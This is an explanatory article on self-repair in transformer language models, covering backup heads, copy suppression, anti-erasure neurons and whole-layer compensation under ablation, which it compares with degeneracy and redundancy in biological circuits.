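# Self-repair in transformers compared with degeneracy in biological circuits

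## What do ablation, redundancy, degeneracy and self-repair mean?

Self-repair and degeneracy are two ways a complex system can keep its output when its parts fail or vary. Self-repair occurs in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. When researchers disable one part of a transformer while it processes a text, parts that act later in the computation often change their own output and restore much of what was lost. In biology, degeneracy means that different structures, or different settings of the same structure, produce the same result. For example, the small nerve circuit that drives the stomach of crabs and lobsters keeps the same rhythm in animals whose cells and synapses differ widely. Both phenomena complicate knockout experiments, in which researchers remove or disable a part of a system to learn what it does.

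### The inference behind a knockout

Knockout experiments are based on the assumption that if a part performs a function, removing the part harms that function. Under this assumption, if removing a part does not harm a function, the part does not perform it.

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts that neurologists long had little besides injured brains to study, and that lesions became the gold standard for showing that a region is necessary for a task. Recordings of brain activity were supposed to show which regions are sufficient, and researchers hoped that the two methods together would identify the necessary and sufficient regions for any task. People who study neural networks reason similarly, a parallel that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect*. They started from the natural expectation that ablation, which replaces a part's output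 during a run, would degrade performance wherever the part matters.

The argument is logically valid, so if its conclusion is false, its premise must be false too. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and either one alone can perform the whole function.

| Part A | Part B | Function that remains | Conclusion from the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 100% | none |
| removed | intact | 100% | A does not perform the function |
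| intact | removed | 100% | B does not perform the function |
| removed | removed | 0% | A, B or both perform the function |

When either of two parts can perform a function alone, removing one at a time suggests that neither does anything, even though removing both destroys the function. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this arrangement an OR gate, after the logic element that is on when either of its inputs is on. In an AND gate, which needs both inputs, single knockouts mislead in the opposite way, because removing either part destroys the whole function and so each part seems to account for 100% of it.

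Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that, in stroke research, only testing every combination of intact and injured regions can establish what each region contributes. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n regions, so the eight regions they studied in each hemisphere required 256. Their patients had only 77 patterns of damage on the left side and 72 on the right, so they used a statistical model to predict the rest. From the full set they compute each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could join. In the table above, A adds everything if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is one half, and the same is true of B. These values describe the two parts far better than the zeros they get when each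 is ablated alone.

Removing a part can even improve a function. Zavaglia and colleagues cite the Sprague effect, in which a lesion of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on one side of the brain can restore some of the vision lost after damage to the visual cortex on the other side. Such a system must contain parts that work against each other, a possibility that matters a good deal for transformers.

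### From text to logits

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each position in the text by a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues write the step as

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention heads and mₗ the output of its MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Since layers only add to the stream, a later part cannot delete what an earlier part wrote; it can only add something that points the opposite way.

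After the last layer, a normalization step divides the vector by its size, σ. A final matrix then converts the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Apart from the division by σ, the steps that produce the logits only add and multiply by fixed numbers. If σ stays fixed, the logit of any token is therefore a sum with one term for each head and each MLP. Researchers usually subtract the average logit first, because raising all logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

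### Kinds of ablation

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a head. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing a head's output on this prompt with its output on "The Louvre is in" removes what the head contributes about the Colosseum but keeps what it contributes about features the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a place. A single replacement is noisy, and McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

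The choice of ablation method affects the result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report a head in the small model Pythia-160M for which zero ablation could raise the logit of the correct token even where the head had been pushing that logit up. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place different ablations on one scale. They ask the model to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute. On their scale, +1 is the part's normal output, −1 is its output on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the part's output no longer separates true from false. Replacing the part's output with its output on the partner statement gives −1, which inverts the signal. Zero and mean ablation land at points that depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt. Two experimenters who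 both say they removed a part may therefore have weakened its signal by quite different amounts.

A researcher can also do the replacement in reverse, running the model on the wrong prompt and inserting one output from the right prompt to see whether that restores the right answer. In the OR case of the table, inserting either A or B alone restores the function, so this procedure finds both of the parts that single knockouts miss. In the AND case it finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat removal as a test of whether a part is necessary and insertion as a test of whether it is sufficient.

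### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Ablating a part can change a logit by two routes. The part's own term disappears from the sum, and every later part that reads the residual stream now receives a different input. McGrath and colleagues separate the routes with definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let Y be the logit of interest, Z the part's output, z its normal value and z′ its value under ablation. Let M stand for all the other parts and m for the values that they take in the intact run. The operator do(...) means that the experimenter forces a quantity to a value. For a given prompt, the total effect and the direct effect of the ablation are

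TE = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z))

DE = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y(do(Z = z))

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is the change in a token's logit when everything else, including σ, is held fixed. To calculate it, we subtract the part's normal output from its ablated output, divide by σ, and take the component for that token. "Direct effect" can also mean what a part adds to the logit in the intact model. If the ablated output adds nothing to the logit, the two values are equal in size but opposite in sign.

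One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since an ablation takes away the part's own contribution and may also break parts that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most prompts and layers of their model. The missing portion is compensation, which covers any change in the remaining parts of a system that offsets the loss of one part. Self-repair is compensation inside a transformer during a single run, with its weights (the numbers fixed in training) unchanged. Rushing and Nanda measure it, in the notation above, as

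self-repair = TE − DE

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablation removes that contribution, so the direct effect (DE) is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the total effect (TE) is −0.2 and self-repair is 0.3, so the rest of the network compensated for three fifths of the loss. This value can exceed 0.5, in which case the model does better without the head. It can also be negative, which for a helpful head means that later parts of the network did worse after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

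The word "repair" is too strong, because nothing in the network is fixed, and on the next run without an ablation it computes exactly as before. The term also covers partial compensation, whereas compensation in the table's OR gate is complete. In McGrath and colleagues' model, self-repair restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

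A system that still works after losing a part has another way to do that part's job. Biologists distinguish redundancy, in which several copies of the same structure have the same function, from degeneracy. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and argue that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review about the immune system, gives the example of a boat with twin engines, which is redundant, and a boat with sails and oars, which is degenerate.

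The standard example is the genetic code. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, called codons, and each codon specifies an amino acid, a building block of proteins. There are 64 codons and only 20 amino acids, so some amino acids must have more than one codon. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* gives the example of serine, which has the codons UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG. A mutation in the third letter of any of these four does not change the protein.

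Single knockouts cannot distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, because sails and oars give the same results in the table above as twin engines. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, distinguish the two by whether the elements are structurally different and so may produce different outputs in different contexts. For example, bad fuel stops both engines, while a calm stops the sails but not the oars. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, a simulation study, treats a deficit that appears only after a particular combination of lesions as a hallmark of degenerate anatomy, but two identical copies would give the same pattern.

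Degeneracy can protect a function without any compensation. When the codon UCU mutates to UCC, for example, no other part of the cell has to change what it does, because both codons code for serine.

### One system or many, before damage or after

Degeneracy can occur within one system or across a population. Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, distinguish the two in human brains. A single brain may contain several systems for one function, which either work together or include some that stay latent during the task. Alternatively, each person may have only one system, which differs between people. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites findings of both kinds. Native Chinese and native English speakers performed equally well at simple arithmetic on the same numerals but showed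 markedly different brain activity. Other work found several neural substrates for braille reading within individuals.

If every brain has both A and B, knocking out A harms nobody. But if half of all people use only A and the other half only B, knocking out A eliminates the function in the first group and leaves the second unaffected, so no individual shows the average loss of 50%. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, writes the relation between input x and output y as y = fᵢ(x), where i marks the individual animal, and warns that the same channel blocker may act strongly in one animal and not at all in another. Self-repair is by definition a property of a single system, since the same network with the same weights is run once intact and once with a part ablated.

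The comparison also depends on whether the output is protected by a state that exists before the damage or by a response that follows it. Bernard shows two computer models of the crustacean stomach circuit that produce nearly the same rhythm with very different cell and synapse properties. He suggests that an animal with the first set of properties could shift to the second if it lost the ability to make a certain channel. The two models establish that both states exist, but showing that a circuit can move between them after damage requires separate evidence.

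In a transformer, the measurement itself has the same ambiguity. McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model whose output is y = x + f, where x is an early part whose normal value is u and f is a later part that responds to it. Ablation sets x to zero. In one version, f always equals −x, so it cancels the early part. In the other, f is zero when x has its normal value and u otherwise.

| Later part | Intact output (x + f) | Ablated output (x + f) | TE | DE | TE − DE |
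|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposes x (f = −x) | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | −u | u |
| takes over from x | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u | 0 | −u | u |

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives the same amount of self-repair in both rows, but McGrath and colleagues call the upper row erasure and reserve the term self-repair for the lower. In the upper row, the later part was already counteracting x, and the ablation only removed what that part was counteracting. The lower row is an idealized backup head, an attention head that takes on a job mainly when the heads that usually do it are ablated. Even this response is limited in a way that a living circuit's is not, because the rule that makes f switch on was in the weights before the ablation.

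One can tell the rows apart by looking at what the later part does in the intact model, or by weakening x gradually. Ahmad and colleagues reason that a part which switches on will stay at its resting level until the signal has dropped far enough, then rise, whereas a counterweight will change in proportion throughout. An experiment that only removes x completely gives one data point besides the intact model, and both curves can pass through it.

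## What happens when a language model loses an attention head or layer?

Three studies from 2022 to 2024 established that later parts of a transformer can offset the loss of earlier ones. Their headline numbers are hard to compare because the studies removed very different amounts of the network, from a single attention head to a whole layer, and measured the damage in different ways.

### Three heads in GPT-2 small

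GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

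Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. For one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its output on a similar sentence with unrelated names, let the change reach the logits, and held all other heads at their normal output. For three heads late in the network, this sharply lowered the logit difference. A head's attention weights sum to 1 over the tokens up to the current one, and the head copies information mainly from the tokens with the most weight. These three heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". They also copy names in general. When the researchers simulated full attention to a given name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call the three "name mover heads". Two other heads, by contrast, lower the logit of the name they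 attend to.

Wang and colleagues next ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average output on sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. These sentences have the same grammar but no right answer, so the replacement keeps what the head contributes about the grammar and removes the information about which name to choose. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2, although removing the heads that supply the answer should have made the model fail.

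Wang and colleagues then repeated their search in the ablated model. Heads that had raised the logit difference slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. The two opposing heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to raise it. Of the heads that now raised it, they excluded those that already had another role in the task and kept the eight with an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They called these the "backup name mover heads".

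The eight backup heads were already active before the knockout, although "backup" suggests that they sit idle until the name movers fail. Four closely resembled the name movers, attending mostly to "Mary" and promoting that name. Two attended equally to both names and promoted both, which adds little to the difference between them. One attended more to the first "John" and promoted it. The last seemed to follow the subject of each clause, so it also favoured "John".

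Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Together, the eight backup heads added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were knocked out. The logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The intact value is lower than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, so the set-ups were not identical, but the model again kept most of its performance.

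Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads' response preserves the output. They removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is about half of the earlier 1.11 increase in the heads' contribution, so other parts of the model probably compensated in turn for the frozen heads.

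### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a much larger network on a different task. Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with the same design as the company's Chinchilla models but less training data. Its developers had not used dropout, the random switching-off of units during training that Wang and colleagues thought might have produced the backup heads. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of whichever token the intact model ranked first, so they measured how well an ablated model keeps its original answer.

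They recorded the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer on the logit of the top token. Then they ablated one layer, recorded the direct effects again, and added up the changes in the layers after it. They calculated this sum, the compensation for the ablated layer, for every layer and every prompt. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many MLP layers that had lowered the logit in the intact model now lowered it less.

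McGrath and colleagues named the increased effect of later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They concede in a footnote that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head's effect increases and the increase does not make up the whole loss.

For each attention layer, they fitted a straight line through the results for all 1,209 prompts, relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation for its loss. The slope gives the fraction of the loss that later layers make up, and it was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth. At the middle layers it was about 0.7, so ablating a layer that had contributed 2 logits to the top token would typically lower that token's logit by only about 0.6.

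The line fit best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost output came back, which depends on the line's slope. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the line would account for 100% of the variance.

After an ablation at layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit less than they had before. Later attention layers contributed a larger share after ablations nearer the start of the network. The Hydra image therefore fits worst at layer 23, although compensation is most regular there.

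Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention because it removes all the layer's heads at once. Short factual prompts are also a narrow sample of the text a language model processes.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed both limitations by ablating one head at a time on ordinary text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, an openly available model with about a billion parameters, on 1 million tokens from The Pile, the text collection it was trained on. For each head and token, they measured the head's direct effect on the logit of the token that actually came next. They then replaced the head's output with its output on other text, measured the logit again and calculated self-repair as TE − DE. Output from unrelated text usually adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so without self-repair the logit would fall by about the head's whole direct effect.

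On a graph of the change in the logit against the head's direct effect, a head with no self-repair falls on the line y = −x, and a head with complete self-repair falls on the horizontal axis. Many heads in Pythia-1B fell between the two, including some in the last layer. Self-repair in the last layer is surprising because Pythia runs each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head, and only the normalization step before the logits can compensate for its loss.

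Rushing and Nanda found self-repair very hard to express as a percentage. On most tokens a head contributes almost nothing directly to the next word's logit, and dividing by a number close to zero gives absurd results. For example, if a head contributes 0.01 and removing it raises the logit by 0.04, self-repair is 0.05, or 500% of the direct effect. So they averaged self-repair, in logits, over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens in every model they tested, though the amount differed widely between heads. These averages give little information about the other 98% of tokens.

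Averages also hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in the smaller Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Another head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation, which suggests that the rest of the network compensated almost completely for its loss. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss. Rushing and Nanda chose these heads by hand, so the plots don't show how common these patterns are.

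They had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, but they did not. They reject any rule of the form "late heads recover 70%", so the share that McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers does not carry over to individual heads. Compensation could look steadier than it is on ordinary text either because a layer's output is the sum of many heads or because prompts that all ask for a fact resemble one another.

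### What the network does not restore

Self-repair offsets a part's direct effect on the logits, and early layers have almost no direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating them still changes the output a great deal, because later layers depend on what the early layers write into the residual stream. Similarly, in preliminary tests on GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the model could still complete the test sentences after losing any one MLP layer except the first. It failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first at once.

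Some parts in the middle of the network also lack an effective substitute. In GPT-2 small, four heads produce a signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had the right one. A misleading signal does more harm than a missing one, so this result can't be compared directly with the knockout of the name movers. But no later head corrected the error, probably because the backup heads depend on the same signal. Rushing and Nanda cite these four heads as an example of a circuit too complex to exist in several layers at once.

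Changing a single neuron can still affect a model's output after all later components have responded to the change. In the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues used, inverting the signal of one or two neurons cut the logit margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57% in four models.

The evidence is less clear for two kinds of head that are common in language models. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes again, the head raises the logit of "B". A previous-token head copies information from the token before the current one. Rushing and Nanda say that neither kind seems to undergo self-repair, but they call this impression anecdotal and give no numbers. They suggest that a model needs these basic operations for almost every text, so it may have heads dedicated to them.

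The way Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair may also explain the impression. Previous-token heads do much of their work by supplying information that induction heads use, and a formula based on direct effects cannot capture this. They call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation.

There is some evidence that when a model loses its main induction heads, other heads do part of their work. Gong and colleagues removed a set of heads, then ablated each remaining head in turn to find those whose ablation now did more damage than it had in the intact model. They applied this method to the induction circuits of eight models. In all eight, adding the heads they found improved the description of the circuit more than adding the same number of random heads did. This comparison doesn't show how much of the output those heads restore.

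### Which models researchers have tested

Since 2024, researchers have tested compensation in more model families, but the models are still small.

| Study | Models | Parts altered | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | three name mover heads together | generated sentences with two names |
| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla 7B | each attention and MLP layer in turn | 1,209 factual prompts |
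| Rushing and Nanda | Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-2 small and medium, Llama-7B | single heads | The Pile |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 small and eight other public models from six architecture families | name mover heads, induction heads | sentences with two names, repeated tokens |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-2 small | one or two neurons, or heads in GPT-2 small | true and false statements, sentences with two names |

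None of these is a frontier model, and the largest one named in the table has 9 billion parameters, so it remains open whether a much larger model would restore more or less of its output than these do. An ablation requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can only run one on models with public weights. A company can also run ablations on its own models, as Google DeepMind did with Chinchilla 7B.

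*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for opposition between layers without removing anything. It measures the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, so each layer partly reversed what the one before it wrote.

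They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so self-repair can occur in a network whose neighbouring layers do not systematically reverse each other.

Language models can also recover from damage to their input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested this in five larger models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by deleting, replacing or misspelling words in their prompts, or mixing in irrelevant sentences. The models often still gave the right answer, though less often as the damage increased. Unlike an ablation, these experiments leave the network intact. The remaining words of a prompt may be enough to determine the answer, in which case no part of the network has to replace another. Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged input and recovery from ablation as related but distinct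 problems.

In one experiment, they trained a small transformer without MLPs on number sequences, corrupted its input and then ablated up to all eight heads in one layer. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to its level without the ablation, so the recovery did not depend on the heads of any particular layer.

Garg and Beck also cite a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues that is closer to the layer ablations at Google DeepMind. In that study, models kept 72 to 95% of their predictions after middle layers were deleted or swapped. This range is not comparable with the 70% of the lost logit that McGrath and colleagues saw restored, because the top token's logit can fall a long way before another token replaces it as the prediction.

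## Which parts of a transformer restore the output, and how?

Later attention heads, neurons in later MLP layers and the normalization step before the logits can each restore part of the output that an ablation removes. Heads do this in two ways. Backup heads copy a word when ablation stops earlier heads from copying it. Other heads lower the logit of a word that earlier components predict, and lower it less when that prediction weakens. Researchers know most about the heads, and nearly all of that knowledge comes from GPT-2 small.

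### How one head affects another

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key from the stream at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets and the less the other positions get.

A head's query depends on everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, including the output of other heads. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers add a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". This vector also changes the queries of heads in later layers, and so affects which words they attend to. Ablating the name movers removes the vector, which shifts the later heads' attention.

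The model's final matrix contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output direction. A token's logit grows as the residual stream extends further along that direction, so a head that copies "Mary" must write a component along Mary's output direction. The head may also write information at right angles to that direction. Later heads can read that information, but it leaves Mary's logit unchanged.

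### Backup heads

The backup heads in GPT-2 small can copy names, but they do little copying on the name task when the model is intact. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the name movers, whose output makes the backup heads attend less to a name that a name mover has already copied.

This result comes from calculations on the model's weights, without running the model on any sentence. The first step was to calculate, for each of 141 names in the vocabulary, what a name mover writes when it copies that name. The second was to calculate how well a later head's query would then match each of the 141 names. The backup heads' queries matched the copied name poorly compared with the other names, while the queries of the two heads that oppose the name movers matched it well.

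In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, which shifts the backup heads' queries, and so their attention, away from "Mary". Knocking out the name movers removes this shift, so the backup heads put more weight on "Mary", copy it as they would any name they attend to, and raise its logit.

Most backup heads do not seem to rely on Mary's output direction to detect that the model already predicts "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by editing the input to the later heads' queries. They removed only the component along Mary's output direction from the output of the name movers and one opposing head, and froze the normalization so that it could not affect the result. If the backup heads relied on that component, removing it should have activated them much as a full ablation does, but the contributions of most of them to the logit difference hardly changed.

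McDougall and colleagues reached the same conclusion by adding growing amounts of one name mover's output to the stream from which later heads compute their queries. As the amount grew, the opposing heads attended more to the right name, even when the researchers added only the component along the name's output direction. The backup heads should have attended less to the name, but with that component alone they did not. They must mostly depend on something else in the name movers' output, which the researchers have not identified.

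Rushing and Nanda speculate that an earlier part of the model may write a signal that a name has to be copied, and that the first head able to do so may copy the name and mark the job as done. If that head were missing, the signal would stay in the residual stream and a later head would act on it. They found that backup heads copy names when given the stream that the name movers normally read, but this intervention is drastic, equivalent to deleting every head and MLP between the name movers and the backup heads. The backup heads also sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes their role in one task better than their general behavior.

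A head in GPT-2 medium gives some support to the idea of a "done" mark. Rushing and Nanda added the head's own output, scaled by 1, 3 and 5, to the stream it reads. The head's direct contribution to the logits then fell by an amount proportional to the scale, so its output contains something that suppresses the head when fed back to it. Other heads contributed more when they read their own output, so the pattern is not general.

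Gong and colleagues found evidence that the backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage of any kind. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal damaged the task and in how far it shifted the model's output. After removing the name movers or one of these matched sets, they ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of ablating each one had grown. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time when they had removed the name movers, but about 40% of the time, no better than chance, when they had removed a matched set.

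### Copy suppression

Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name they attend to. The stronger is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text, where its behaviour makes more sense than on the name task. For example, partway through the network the model predicts that "All's fair in love and" continues with "love", because words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

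McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In their account, earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text. L10H7's query then matches the key at the word's earlier position, so the head attends to it. The head writes against that word's output direction, which lowers the word's logit.

Researchers used the weights of L10H7 to check its attention and suppression separately. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attends only to that token, the token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, if the residual stream contains only that token's output direction, the head's query matches that token better than any other. These calculations use idealized inputs, and on real text the head's attention also depends on information outside the predicted word's output direction. Copy suppression, like the backup heads, therefore relies on signals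 that researchers cannot yet interpret.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of L10H7's behaviour this accounts for by deleting everything the head does except lower the logits of tokens that it attends to and that the model strongly predicts. On a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, this reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities. The figure is 82% when measured by the average change in the model's prediction error, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, whether it helped or hurt.

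On the name task, the answer is a word that has already appeared, so L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" just as it lowers that of "love", even though "Mary" is correct. Ablating the name movers weakens the model's prediction of "Mary" before L10H7 acts, so the head attends to "Mary" less and suppresses it less. To confirm that the name movers control this attention, McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the two opposing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on sentences with unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the sentence, with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

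A suppressing head that attends equally to both names lowers their logits by similar amounts, so it barely affects the difference between them. If its attention shifts slightly towards the wrong name, it lowers that name's logit more, which favours the correct name. This may be why Wang and colleagues saw one of the opposing heads start to help after their knockout.

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the self-repair on the name task comes from these two heads. They calculated how much the ablation changed the direct contribution of each part after the name movers to the logit difference, then divided each change by the sum of all the changes. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39%, and other later parts, including the backup heads, accounted for the rest.

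The 39% figure comes from one task in one small model, so copy suppression may not account for the same share of self-repair in other language models. The name task may overstate that share, because every correct answer in it is a word that the head tends to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found heads with the same attention pattern in GPT-2 medium, and weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either.

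Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the importance of L10H7 with a different method. They weakened the signal from two of the name movers step by step and recorded how the contributions of ten later heads changed. Reducing the signal from its normal value to the neutral midpoint raised L10H7's contribution to the logit difference by about 0.89, against 0.13 for the next most responsive head. Heads also tended to respond more strongly when the name movers' output aligned more closely with what their queries read (a rank correlation of 0.82). There was no such correlation for their keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head copies. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers act on later heads by changing where those heads attend. However, ten heads in one circuit are a small sample. Several of the heads with small responses were backup heads, and Ahmad and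 colleagues take this as evidence that these heads too already oppose the name movers in the intact model.

The two opposing heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so there is less for L11H10 to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7, L11H10 took over part of the suppression. Here the compensation preserves the suppression, so it keeps the suppressed word's logit down. Ahmad and colleagues also found that L11H10's response depends on L10H7. L11H10 responded irregularly to the name movers' signal until they also controlled L10H7, after which its response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep.

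### Anti-erasure neurons

MLP neurons can compensate much as L10H7 does, by opposing a prediction less after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen this opposition, which they call erasure, in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced the loss of erasure, which they call anti-erasure, to individual neurons.

In a simple example, an early part of the transformer adds x to a token's logit. A later part reads that output and subtracts 0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. Ablating the early part removes its x, but it also stops the later part from subtracting 0.7x. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, although the direct effect of the ablation is −x, and the difference of 0.7x counts as self-repair.

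The example depends on the later part taking the earlier part's output as input. If something further upstream caused both contributions instead, the later part would still subtract 0.7x after the ablation. The pair's contribution would fall from 0.3x to −0.7x, a loss of the full x with no self-repair. Two parts that push in opposite directions therefore count as erasure only if one causes the other's opposition, and an experimenter has to intervene to find out whether it does.

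Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the next-to-last layer of Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which the final MLP layer restored the most. On each of these tokens, they picked out the neuron that restored the most. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole, however, raised the correct token's logit on almost all of these tokens, so measuring only whole layers would not have shown that neurons within it were lowering that logit.

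Rushing and Nanda report that a few neurons could often account for the vast majority of self-repair in a model's final MLP layer. They ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the layer's neurons by how much of the head's direct effect each one restored. In Llama-7B, the top neuron of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of the direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. They call the concentration in a few neurons anecdotal and give no summary figure for it, because slight changes to the set-up could quickly change the number.

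Rushing and Nanda estimate that when the head is removed, about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly change their direct effect, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel out. The top neurons can therefore account for a large share of the layer's repair even though many others change. For example, suppose that five neurons together restore 0.5 logits, and thousands of others add 0.1 in total and take away 0.2. The layer restores 0.4, so the five neurons account for 125% of its repair.

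The neurons that do the repairing also change from prompt to prompt. For the same head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that restored the most on each token, and no neuron was listed for more than 16% of the tokens. But the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda suspect a link to suppression neurons, which other researchers had found in GPT-2 models. Suppression neurons lower the logits of groups of related words.

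A difference between neurons and attention heads would produce this pattern. A neuron always writes along the same direction, and its activation sets only how much it writes, so it can lower the logits of only a fixed set of words. What a head writes depends on the words it attends to, so L10H7 can suppress almost any word in the vocabulary, whereas the MLP layers need different neurons for different words. A researcher who wanted to ablate the compensating neurons together with a head would have to find them again for each prompt.

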